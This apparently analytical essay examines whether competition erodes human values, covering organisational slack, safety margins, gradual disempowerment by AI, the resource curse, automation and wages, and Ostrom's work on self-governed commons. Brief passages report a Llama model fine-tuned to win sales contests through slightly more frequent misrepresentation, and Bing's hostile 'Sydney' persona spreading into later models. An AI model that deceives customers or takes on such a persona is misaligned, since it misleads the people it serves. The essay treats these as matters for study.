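Huber and colleagues measured how much competition tempts people to act immorally by comparing their behavior with and without it. Nobody left the market or copied the winners, so the study did not measure selection, which could have a large effect over time even if the average effect of temptation is small.

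The Llama model's sales pitches give a rough idea of how quickly selection might spread a modest advantage. Suppose sellers compete in random pairs each week, and the loser adopts the winner's model. If the trained version starts with 1% of sellers and wins 56.2% of contests with the original, it would reach 99% in about 75 weeks.

Yet the takeover would raise misrepresentation only from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches. Selection would destroy honesty only if new models kept appearing, each more deceptive and more successful than the last. If each takeover raised misrepresentation by the same 14%, more than half of all pitches would mislead customers after 24 takeovers. Customers would probably stop believing sales pitches well before that. Sellers would then gain less by lying, but honest sellers would also find it harder to convince anyone.

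Average behaviour can also be a poor guide to a market where the least scrupulous seller sets the standard. Suppose one potential seller in a hundred is willing to deceive customers. A market with five sellers has a 95% chance of containing no deceivers, while one with 300 has a 5% chance, even though the typical seller is equally honest in both.

Values that customers, workers or investors will pay for can survive intense competition, and so can an owner's scruples if she can cover their cost. The claim that such competition removes every value people can trade away is therefore too strong. The values most at risk are those that only the owner cares about, in a market where customers favor firms without them and at least one rival has already abandoned them.

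## Slack in organisations and the loss of safety margins

An owner can act on her scruples only if she has money or time beyond what she needs to compete. Management researchers call such spare resources organisational slack, and since the 1950s they have argued about whether firms are better off with it. Much of this slack also serves as a safety margin, and a firm can cut it for years before anyone discovers what it protected against.

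### Cushion or waste

Richard Cyert and James March gave slack its usual definition in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, any of whom may leave if the firm gives them too little. Slack is the difference between the firm's total resources and the least it must pay to keep every member. If a worker who would stay for $50,000 earns $55,000, the extra $5,000 is slack. Executive perks and prices lower than customers would insist on are also slack.

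These extra payments settle conflicts, because a firm with money to spare can satisfy people with different aims without choosing between them. They also protect the firm when income falls. A firm that takes in $10 million a year and needs $9 million to keep everybody can lose a tenth of its income before anyone has a reason to leave, although some people will lose perks.

Harvey Leibenstein saw similar slack as waste. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, noted that economists usually estimated that monopolies and tariffs cost a country less than 1% of its income by distorting prices. Yet when productivity advisers from the International Labour Organization visited firms in Asia and Israel, they often cut the unit cost of an operation by more than 25%, without new capital, through simple changes such as rearranging a workshop. Two Egyptian oil refineries stood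 less than half a mile apart, yet for years labour productivity at one was nearly double that at the other. Leibenstein thought managers often knew of better methods but lacked a strong enough reason to use them. Some firms in Pakistan returned to their old methods after the advisers left. He admitted he hadn't shown that these firms were typical.

According to Perelman (2011) in *Retrospectives*, the economist George Stigler led the criticism of this idea. Stigler argued that a worker who takes it easy is producing leisure, which the worker values even if the employer doesn't. That seems right to me, and it means some of what Leibenstein called waste is what Alexander wants to protect.

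Leibenstein also described a case in which workers and owners could both have gained. Experiments during and after the First World War showed that cutting the working day from ten hours to eight often raised total output, because tired people work badly and have accidents. Many firms could have made more money by giving their workers more free time, but most didn't until unions and new laws forced them to.

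### Three kinds of slack

Researchers who wanted to settle the argument had to measure slack, and for a long time few of them tried. L. J. Bourgeois complained about this in *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981) and proposed measures that anyone could take from a firm's accounts. Two years later he and Jitendra Singh sorted slack by how easily a firm can get at it:

- Available slack is uncommitted, such as idle cash.
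- Recoverable slack has already turned into costs, such as a larger head office than the firm needs. The firm can get the money back by making cuts.
- Potential slack is whatever the firm could raise from outside by borrowing or selling shares.

Some forms of slack are more useful than others in an emergency. A firm can spend cash the same day, while freeing money by cutting a head office takes months. Potential slack, such as the ability to borrow, may vanish just when the firm needs it, because a crisis also frightens lenders.

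Nobody knows what a firm with zero slack would look like, so Bourgeois and Singh suggested measuring slack by tracking yearly changes in items such as cash, inventory and overheads, mostly relative to sales. But a firm's accounts don't show how many of its administrators it could do without. Lewis (2013), in *A Review and Analysis of the Effects of Financial Slack*, adds that many studies count all of a firm's cash as slack, including money already set aside for planned spending.

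Managers also hide slack. Sigerstad (2004), in *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?*, cites a review in which 80% of managers admitted building it into their budgets. His own research on the car industry found that firms' past habits predicted their slack much better than good or bad times did. Manufacturers were cutting inventory while their suppliers held more of it. This makes the manufacturers' accounts look leaner, although some of the inventory may only have moved to their suppliers.

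### Whether slack helps firms

Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, expected firms to innovate most with a moderate amount of slack. People with no slack can't try anything that might fail, much as Alexander's animals can't evolve an eye if competition kills every intermediate form. People with too much lose discipline and let bad projects run on. Data from 264 departments of two multinational companies showed this pattern, an inverted U. To measure slack, Nohria and Gulati asked managers how badly output would suffer if their staff spent 10% of their time on unrelated work, or if the budget fell by 10%. A department whose output would hardly suffer had plenty of slack. This measure is closer to the definition of slack than anything in the accounts, though it depends on managers being honest.

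Lewis doubts that innovation falls at high levels of slack, because the evidence for this rests on a few outlying firms. Innovation may just stop rising. He also points out that the advice to hold about as much slack as similar firms do is hard to follow when rivals keep their levels secret.

The famous success stories are even weaker evidence, because they leave out the side projects that came to nothing. 3M credits the Post-it Note to its 1948 decision to let employees spend 15% of their paid time on side projects, and Google says its 20% rule produced Gmail. MIT's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?* reports that few companies, if any, have kept such a scheme for as long as 3M.

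There is much more data on financial performance. *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues, 2004) combined 80 samples from 66 studies and found that firms with more of any of the three kinds of slack performed better. But success also creates slack, since profitable firms pile up cash and can borrow easily. If slack came first, earlier slack should predict performance better than current slack does, but it didn't for recoverable or potential slack.

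In *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* (2018), Carnes, Xu and colleagues still described the evidence on whether slack improves performance as mixed. They tested the idea that slack improves performance through the competitive moves it pays for. If they are right, slack raises profits when a firm spends it on competing, but their research doesn't show that an owner would profit from spending it on something else, such as free concerts.

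In *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments*, Bradley (2010) used nine years of data on 951 new manufacturing firms and found that financial slack helped most where conditions were hostile but stable. In early 2020 the pandemic cut off many firms' income almost overnight. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Kevin Rageth and René Stulz found that share prices fell 9.7 percentage points less at firms with high financial flexibility (roughly, more cash and less debt) than at inflexible firms in the same industry. Hardly any firm had saved up because it foresaw a pandemic, so this is better evidence that slack itself helped. However, share prices reflect what investors expected and don't show which firms survived.

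### Why nobody notices a missing margin

If slack is so useful in a crisis, it's odd that firms keep cutting it. A simple queue shows why. Suppose a hospital has one scanner, patients arrive at random, and scans vary widely in length. If the scanner is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait, measured in scan lengths, is

$$W = \frac{u}{1-u}$$

| Time the scanner is busy | Average wait, in scan lengths | Average wait if a scan takes 30 minutes |
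|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 2 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 49.5 hours |

A manager who sees the scanner standing idle for a fifth of the day can send it more patients. Raising its use from 80% to 95% produces 19% more scans, and the gain appears in the next monthly report. The average wait also rises from 2 hours to 9.5, but someone other than the manager has to deal with that. If demand then rises by another 3% and stays there, the average wait eventually reaches nearly 23 hours, compared with about 2 hours 20 minutes at a hospital that started at 80%.

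Some idle time is waste. If ten scanners share one queue and are each busy 90% of the time, the average wait is only about 20 minutes, because a long scan on one machine doesn't hold everyone up. So a big hospital can safely run closer to capacity than a small one, and a manager who merges two departments may save money at no risk. But head office can't easily tell useful idle time from waste. Friedberg's *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management* describes slack as partly hidden reserves that let people escape the constraints management puts on them, so managers have an obvious reason to want those reserves gone.

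Safety margins are even harder to see. Suppose a dangerous operation has three independent safeguards, and each fails one time in a hundred. All three fail together once in a million operations. If a plant performs the operation 100 times a year, it can expect one accident every 10,000 years. If a manager removes one safeguard to save money, the expected gap between accidents drops to 100 years, but she still has a 95% chance of seeing no accident in five years in the job. She gets the credit for the savings, and her successor inherits two safeguards and an excellent safety record. If he removes another, the plant can expect an accident every year.

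### The drift towards accidents

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described how organisations lose their safety margins in a 1997 paper, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictured an organisation's way of working as a point that moves within three boundaries, which mark bankruptcy, the most work that staff will put up with, and the limit of safe operation. Managers push the point away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers push it away from overwork by finding easier ways to do things. Both tend to move it towards accidents.

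Risk can grow in an organisation without anyone deciding to take more of it. People vary how they work from day to day and keep whatever turns out cheaper or easier. Managers can see the danger of bankruptcy in the accounts, and workers can tell from their tiredness that they are overworked. But where there are several layers of protection, breaching one usually has no visible effect, so people get no warning that they are approaching the limit of safe operation.

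Rasmussen concluded that disasters such as Bhopal, the Zeebrugge ferry and Chernobyl came from this sort of drift, under pressure to cut costs in an aggressively competitive environment. His mechanism is persuasive, but Chernobyl is an awkward example of competition because a Soviet ministry ran the plant and had no rivals for its customers. Production targets can evidently create similar pressure, so ending competition wouldn't by itself preserve safety margins.

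In 2005 Rasmussen and Richard Cook, an anaesthetist, applied the idea to hospitals in the paper "Going Solid". Nuclear plant operators say a vessel has gone solid when water fills the space above it that normally holds steam. Steam is compressible and cushions changes in pressure, so without it a small change in temperature makes the pressure jump.

Empty hospital beds absorb surges in demand, much as steam in a boiler absorbs changes in pressure. On an ordinary day, the emergency department can be overwhelmed without disrupting surgery. But when intensive care is full, a patient who needs a bed there after surgery has to wait in the operating theatre or recovery room, so the next operation can't start. Doctors then look for the intensive care patient who would be least at risk if moved. Each patient's treatment comes to depend on the condition of all the others, and a delay anywhere spreads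 through the hospital. Cook and Rasmussen thought an organisation could work fairly safely near its limit if it moved in small steps and its staff knew where the limit was. They worried more about hospitals that swing abruptly back and forth across it.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped liquid into a 170-foot tower whose level gauge measured only the bottom nine feet. The gauge showed the level falling while the tower filled almost to the top, and a separate alarm failed to sound. The liquid spilled into an old vent system that released it into the open air, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed fifteen people, all in or near temporary trailers close to the vent, and injured 180 others.

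The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report found that most of the safety margins were already gone. Operators had been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and one person at the control board was running three units. Because too little liquid could damage a furnace, operators had overfilled the tower in most earlier start-ups, without disaster. BP and the previous owner, Amoco, had passed up several chances to replace the vent with a flare, which burns off escaping vapour. BP had aimed to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair.

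The refinery's managers took its 2004 injury rate, the lowest in its history, as a sign that things were going well. But such rates mostly count falls, cuts and burns, so they are of very little use in judging the chance of an explosion.

BP had ample slack as a company, with profits of more than $15 billion in 2004, but the control room had almost none. A rich firm can still run its plants at the limit if each plant has to compete for money within the firm, so a large company surplus doesn't guarantee a safety margin where the work is done.

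### When safety pays

Accidents are expensive, which gives even a firm that cares only about profit a reason to prevent them. But liability punishes the firm after the accident, when the managers who removed the safety margin have often moved to other jobs. BP set aside more than $1.5 billion to compensate the victims of the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. Yet five years later the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP, exploded and killed eleven people, and the spill eventually cost the company over $60 billion.

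Airlines are the best evidence that competition need not erode safety. Accident rates kept falling after the United States deregulated fares and routes in 1978, although many people had feared that price competition would make flying more dangerous. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that an airline's shares dropped after a crash only if the airline was at fault, so investors evidently expected careless airlines to lose money. For almost 16 years after a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people, no crash of an American airliner killed more than one passenger.

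Still, I doubt that competition is the main reason airlines are safe. Passengers hear about crashes and know which airline was involved, while drivers don't know which refinery made their petrol. Pilots also share their passengers' risk. Regulators inspect airlines closely, and since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for reporting near misses, which gives the industry some of the warning that Rasmussen thought was missing. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines, especially smaller ones, had more accidents, as one would expect if safety depended on slack and competition reduced it.

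Even the aviation industry can miss a shrinking safety margin. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found 15,214 occasions in the airport's records between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile of each other, with less than 400 feet between their altitudes. Nobody had acted on these warnings in time to prevent the collision.

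### Slack that the law requires

Fuel is heavy, so an airline can save money by carrying less. American rules require an airliner on a domestic flight to carry enough to reach its destination, go on to another airport if the weather might require it, and then fly for 45 more minutes. Every airline bears the cost of this reserve, so none gains an advantage by cutting it. The rule works like an enforced version of the Filter Pact on Alexander's lake.

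Banks have a stronger temptation to cut their safety margins. Suppose a cautious bank gets 10% of its funding from shareholders and its rival gets 4%, and both borrow the rest. If each earns 1% a year on its assets after all costs, the cautious bank earns its shareholders 10% a year and its rival earns its own 25%, so the rival looks much better run. But if both banks' assets then lose 5% of their value, the rival becomes insolvent and the cautious bank survives.

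The international Basel III rules require banks to have shareholders' funds equal to at least 4.5% of their risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. A bank that dips into the buffer has to limit its dividends and bonuses. Countries agreed on the first Basel rules in 1988, partly because American and British banks complained about foreign rivals that could operate with less shareholder funding.

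A required reserve can become useless if nobody dares to use it. The economist Charles Goodhart tells of a traveller who arrives at a station late at night and finds a taxi, but the driver refuses to take him because a local rule says that one taxi must always be waiting there. In 2020 regulators urged banks to use their buffers, but most banks held on to them.

Electricity grids can have reserves that exist on paper but fail when people need them. A grid's reserve margin is the percentage by which its generating capacity exceeds peak demand. Planners in much of North America aim for a margin large enough that shortages force blackouts only about once in ten years, and some grids pay power stations to be available. Such targets work well if power stations break down independently. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze power stations and gas supplies together, just as people turned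 up their heating. Owners had saved money for years by not protecting their equipment against that kind of cold. Millions of homes lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths.

A law that protects a safety margin occasionally also protects something people value for its own sake. After the crash near Buffalo, the US aviation regulator gave airline pilots longer rest periods, including time for eight hours' sleep. It left out pilots who fly only cargo, who need as much sleep as anyone else but carry no passengers, because it calculated that the cost to cargo airlines would exceed the benefit.

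## Whether markets and elections stay tied to human wants

Alexander's third brake on destructive competition is the tie to human wants. Workers can leave, customers can refuse to buy, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even ruthless competitors have to give these people some of what they want. Airline passengers, for example, protect their pilots' sleep without meaning to, because a tired pilot endangers people who buy tickets and vote.

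### How the tie loosens on a coffee plantation

Suppose a picker on the Ethiopian plantation in Alexander's essay gathers coffee worth $6 a day and could earn $4 elsewhere. The owner has to pay about $4, because at $3 the pickers would leave. If a baby boom leaves five applicants for every job and the best alternative pays $1.50, the wage can fall to $1.50, though the coffee still sells for $6. If someone then invents a robot that does the same work for $1 a day, the owner won't pay a person more than $1.

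Customers can also restrain the owner, but only over what they can find out. Suppose spraying a toxic pesticide would add $20,000 to the year's profits, but customers who learned about it would buy other coffee and reduce profits by $200,000. The owner gains on average by spraying if the chance of discovery is below 10%. The customers' illness affects this calculation only if it makes discovery more likely. The rare bird in Alexander's example has even less protection. If neither customers nor workers care about it, a gain of $1 is enough reason for the owner to clear its habitat.

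People can often repair this sort of damage if they have money, labour to withhold or political influence. Inspectors can test coffee for pesticides, pickers can form a union, and voters can protect the bird. The robot worries me more than the pesticide because, if enough jobs are automated, people lose much of their means of repairing such damage elsewhere.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry from one plantation to a whole society. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. Firms and governments would keep replacing people with machines that did the job better, and those that refused would fall behind.

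In their account, people influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and also simply because the institutions need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Most of the economy therefore consists of people producing things for other people, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work.

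Governments depend on people too. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to educate them and sometimes to give them a say. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to shoot at a crowd, especially one that includes their relatives. AI systems that staffed the police, did the paperwork and generated most of the tax revenue would remove these restraints all at once.

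Cultural ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if machines could also create ideas and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but Sydney seems to have spread partly because models can easily imitate the character.

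A healthy institution may not be able to rescue a failing one. If wages collapse, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the burden to the state. Citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer relied on their taxes. The companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying against the tax, as tobacco companies spent theirs to influence laws and public attitudes.

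This is a good reason not to count on checks and balances, but the influence can also run the other way. Millions of people who lose their jobs while they can still vote are a powerful group. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of gradual disempowerment commonly assume uninterrupted technological progress. An angry electorate could interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues are more convincing about what would happen after people lost their leverage than about why they would fail to use it beforehand.

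### What happened in oil states

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' earnings. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, these governments should be less responsive to their people, and many are. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviews the research and finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

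Others have doubted that oil is to blame. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argue that comparisons between countries can mislead. Weak courts, for instance, might keep a country dependent on oil by discouraging other industries, and might also help a dictator stay in power. When Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, using data back to 1800, they found no resource curse. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross reexamined the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They accepted that there might have been no curse before the 1970s but found a pronounced one since about 1980. They attribute the change to the upheavals of the 1970s, which let governments in developing countries capture the oil profits.

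The effects of declining oil production may be better evidence. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), Andersen, Hamang and Ross studied 36 countries whose production had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. Many other countries also became more democratic in those decades, so the comparison with the general trend is more informative. Fifteen years after the peak, the oil countries' democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to that trend, and those of larger producers by about 20.

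I think this evidence supports the analogy, but it doesn't make the outcome inevitable. van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana as resource-rich countries that have done well. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, so voters already had some control over the government that received the money. This suggests countries would do better to settle who controls the income from AI before most of it arrives.

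AI could be worse than oil in two ways. An oil-rich ruler still needs human soldiers and officials, but AI might replace them as well. Income from AI might also keep growing, whereas oil fields eventually run dry.

### Wages when machines can do everything

Economists disagree about how badly full automation would hurt workers. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, picture all human work as a collection of small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do a fraction Φ of the tasks, and people can do any of them. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any one holds back the rest. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is

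$$Y = \frac{A}{\dfrac{\Phi^2}{K} + \dfrac{(1-\Phi)^2}{L}}$$

where *K* is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers), *L* is the number of workers and *A* is productivity. The wage is what one more worker would add to output.

The formula applies while labour is scarce. Once machines can do so many tasks that some people have to compete with them directly, output becomes *A*(*K* + *L*), and a worker earns only as much as one unit of capital. The table starts from Korinek and Suh's initial values and varies the level of automation and the amount of capital.

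| Tasks machines can do | Capital (start = 1) | Output (start = 100) | Wage (start = 100) | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1 | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 80% | 1 | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 80% | 10 | 434 | 490 | 74% |
| 95% | 10 | 1,058 | 182 | 11% |
| 100% | 10 | 1,100 | 36 | 2% |

Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation, which can lower wages by making workers less scarce, and new capital, which raises wages by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Workers can do well for a long time. In the table, when machines can do 95% of tasks, workers still earn 82% more than at the start. Their pay then falls by four-fifths as machines become able to do the last 5%.

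Wages therefore depend heavily on the speed of automation. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation drives wages down, but they start to recover around the ninth year because a long list of harder tasks remains. Society could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people, and enough of these would keep labour scarce.

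Restrepo (2025) is less pessimistic about wages in *We Won't be Missed*. He points out that computing power always has other uses, so a person who can do a machine's job is worth what that machine's computing power could produce elsewhere. Wages stay above zero but stop rising with the economy.

Workers' share of income still shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second for a human brain and about 10<sup>21</sup> for all the world's computers. On these figures, eight billion people together have far more computing power than all existing computers. But if computers' total power grew a billionfold, workers' share of income would be below 1%.

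Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and go back to working as they used to. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument assumes human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers in such a zone would also need machines, and full automation more than triples the rent on a machine from its starting level. After paying that rent, the workers would keep no more than the low wage outside the zone. Land could cause the same problem, though Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

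Even if labour's share of income fell to zero, that alone wouldn't stop the economy from serving people. If the machines' owners are human and spend their income, firms will compete to please them. A coffee plantation with no human pickers, for example, would still have to produce coffee that people want to buy.

Firms would try to please people in proportion to their wealth, and the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares held by households. Redistribution could fix this imbalance quite cheaply. In the last row of the table, a 10% tax on capital's income, shared equally among the workers, would bring each worker's total income to about twice its starting level. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns.

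### Whether people could keep control without working

People could live well without jobs if they owned enough capital or received enough from those who did. Whether this could last depends on why others would keep respecting their claims to that capital or income.

Property is strongly protected because rich and poor owners both rely on it. A government that seized small shareholdings would alarm people with large ones. But owners can keep their property and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. People who spend their dividends would also lose influence to owners who reinvest theirs.

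People don't have to be useful to have legal rights. Courts protect retired and severely disabled people who will never work again, but most of them have relatives who work and vote, and nearly everyone expects to grow old. European powers and the early United States often needed Native American nations as allies and trading partners, but the United States later broke many of its treaties with them, when it had less to fear from doing so. A right is most secure when the people who enforce it might one day need it themselves, which would no longer be true if policing were mostly automated.

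I think the vote is the best protection, because it gives a billionaire and an unemployed worker the same formal power. Few pensioners work, yet they receive large transfers in most rich democracies, partly because they vote. A majority without jobs could vote itself an income for as long as the government obeyed election results. But a government with an automated army could ignore an election defeat without needing any soldier's support. Persuasive AI might also change what voters ask for.

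The other hope is AI that works for its users. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates to represent people in negotiations and legal systems that are too fast or complicated for them to follow. A delegate could also tell a customer which plantation uses the toxic pesticide. But delegates need computing power, so someone with little money might have a weak one. Loyal delegates don't remove multipolar traps either. If a thousand fish farmers each had one, the delegates would switch off all thousand filters unless they could also make a binding agreement.

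These protections are strongest while people still have economic leverage, so waiting until labour is worthless would be a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that sacrifice growth to keep people in charge may lose power to countries that don't.

### Evidence so far

When Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025, the economy still depended heavily on people. Labour's share of American GDP had stayed close to 60% for over a century. Firms already let software recommend products, trade and manage logistics, but people still guided most economic activity. This is only mildly reassuring, because healthy wages now don't rule out a later collapse. In the simulation by Korinek and Suh where full automation takes 20 years, wages also hold up at first.

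### Signs of a weaker tie

A lasting fall in labour's share of income, together with a fall in the share of spending that ordinary households control, would be a better warning than job losses alone that markets had stopped serving people. Young programmers who lost their jobs but soon found others, or received a share of the profits, would still be customers whom firms had to please.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For governments, they would track the use of AI in the police and the army, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. They would also check whether democratic procedures still change what governments do. Recording how often strikes and boycotts succeed would also be useful, because these could stop working while people were still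 well off.

Individual income tax and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, so the government loses money when its citizens are out of work. If taxes on AI companies replaced most of that revenue, the government could let millions of people stay unemployed and lose much less money.

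## Coordination without a ruler, from fisheries to AI developers

If workers and taxpayers lose their leverage over firms and governments, they will depend more on coordination, the last of Alexander's brakes. He thinks coordination can last only under a power that nobody can defy, like Steve as King of the Lake. But competitors often restrain one another without such a ruler, mostly where they expect to keep dealing with each other and can see who is cheating.

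### The same lake, month after month

Steve's reasons for switching off his filter apply only to a single month. Suppose the farmers agree to filter for as long as everybody does, and to switch off for good if anyone cheats. A farmer who keeps filtering earns $700 every month. One who cheats earns $999 once, then nothing once the others switch off their filters too.

Let *d* be the weight a farmer puts on a dollar next month relative to a dollar now. Filtering forever is worth 700 + 700*d* + 700*d*² and so on, which adds up to 700/(1 − *d*). Filtering therefore pays if

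$$\frac{700}{1-d} \geq 999$$

or whenever *d* is at least about 0.30. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a year values next month's dollar at more than 99 cents. Since *d* can also include the chance that the lake will still be there, the agreement would hold even if the farmers expected a 50% chance of losing the lake every month.

Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. It works only if the farmers can tell who is cheating, which is hard when one farm's waste costs each neighbour $1 out of $700. If they took a year to notice, a cheat would collect $999 twelve times and *d* would have to be at least 0.90, which a patient farmer would still easily meet. But patience doesn't help if they can never tell cheating from a bad month for fish.

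Having more farms makes this worse. Suppose each filter has a one in a thousand chance of breaking in any month. With a thousand farms, the chance that at least one breaks that month is 63%, so a grim trigger would end cooperation by accident within two months on average. With ten farms it would take about eight years. The threat is also hard to believe on a big lake, because each neighbour would have to give up $699 a month to punish someone who cost him $1.

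The threat of punishment also fails to deter cheating if the prize is large enough. At a *d* of 0.99, a future of clean water is worth $70,000 to a farmer, so he would cheat if he could make more than that in a single month. If the prize also let him buy out or expel the other farmers, they could not punish him later.

The farmers could try a pact that lapses when too few people belong to it. If *k* farms filter, each of them earns *k* − 300 dollars a month, so a pact is profitable for its members once it has 301 of them. If it has 400, a member who leaves goes from $100 a month to $399, and the other 399 carry on because they still earn $99 each. Members keep leaving until 301 remain, earning $1 each, while the 699 outsiders earn $301. The economist Scott Barrett found a similar pattern in models of environmental treaties in the 1990s. Treaties with no outside enforcer tended to achieve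 the least when the potential gains from cooperation were largest. To keep all thousand farms, members would need to make staying out cost more than $299 a month, perhaps by refusing to do business with outsiders.

### How fishers and farmers enforce their own rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) objected that theorists treat people who share a resource like suspects held in separate cells. Fishers can talk to each other and change the rules. They can also write their own contract and hire someone to enforce it, and they won't sign if enforcement would cost more than the contract is worth.

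One of her examples is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which Fikret Berkes had studied. In the early 1970s about a hundred fishers were competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative developed a system through more than a decade of trial and error. Each September the fishers listed every usable spot, spaced so that one net wouldn't block the fish from the next, and the licensed fishers drew lots. From September to January each boat moved one spot east every day, and from January to May it moved west. This gave everyone an equal chance at the fish migrating along the coast.

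The system needed no guards. A fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would be there early, so an intruder would meet the person with the most reason to object. The others backed him up because their own turns depended on the same rule. They settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse. The rotation did not by itself limit the total catch, so it addressed conflict over fishing spots more directly than overfishing.

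Officials would have needed years of fishing there to draw the same map. Ostrom also describes how rulers can destroy existing restraint. When governments in countries such as Thailand and Nepal nationalised forests that villages had managed for generations, some employed too few foresters to enforce the new rules and paid them so little that many took bribes. The villages' old limits lapsed, and anyone could cut the forests.

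Ostrom looked for specific rules that successful communities had in common and couldn't find any. She found broader regularities, which she called design principles. In their updated form they are roughly these:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
- Most users have a say in changing the rules.
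- The monitors are users themselves or answer to them, and they check the resource as well as the people.
- Penalties start small and increase for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government accepts their right to make rules.
- Where the resource belongs to a larger system, local bodies work within larger ones.

In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reported that she and her colleagues had found no community that used a grim trigger, which permanently ends cooperation after one violation. Small penalties make more sense when a violation can be an accident, such as a broken filter. Some villages handle policing by having young men take turns as guards and keep the fines.

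Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, scored 91 later studies from 1 (strongly against the principles) to 5 (strongly for them). The average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so the critics relied more on argument than on fieldwork. They also coded 77 cases. A case fitted a principle if it succeeded with the principle in place or failed without it. For every principle, the cases that fitted outnumbered those that didn't by at least two to one.

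Bias among sympathetic researchers probably doesn't explain this result, since studies that never mentioned the principles supported them at least as well. But nobody assigned rules to villages at random, and people who already trust each other may find it easier both to organise monitoring and to look after a forest.

Self-government is also not universal. In one set of cases Ostrom describes, 11 of 44 groups of fishers had no organisation. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well. She says government-run systems did worse, but gives their success rate as both 40% and seven out of twelve (58%), so the size of the difference is unclear.

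Her laboratory experiments suggest that even unenforceable promises can help. Eight people divided tokens between a shared resource and an investment with a fixed return. The group would earn the most with 36 tokens in the shared resource, but theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64, which would yield only about 40% of the possible extra income. Groups that couldn't communicate put in even more. When players could talk face to face, they overused the resource less, although nobody could enforce their promises.

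These communities had advantages that rival countries lack. Alanya's fishers knew one another, and each year they left their signed list with the mayor and the local gendarmes, under a national law that recognised cooperatives. No ruler ran the arrangement day to day, but the state backed it. Ostrom herself lists reasons groups fail, including powerful members who profit from the present arrangement and outside changes too fast for people to adjust their rules.

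### Agreements between countries

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known example of successful coordination without a world government. It controls CFCs and similar chemicals, which were once common in fridges and spray cans and which destroy the ozone layer that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed it, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the substances it covers. In January 2023, a UN-backed scientific panel expected ozone to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

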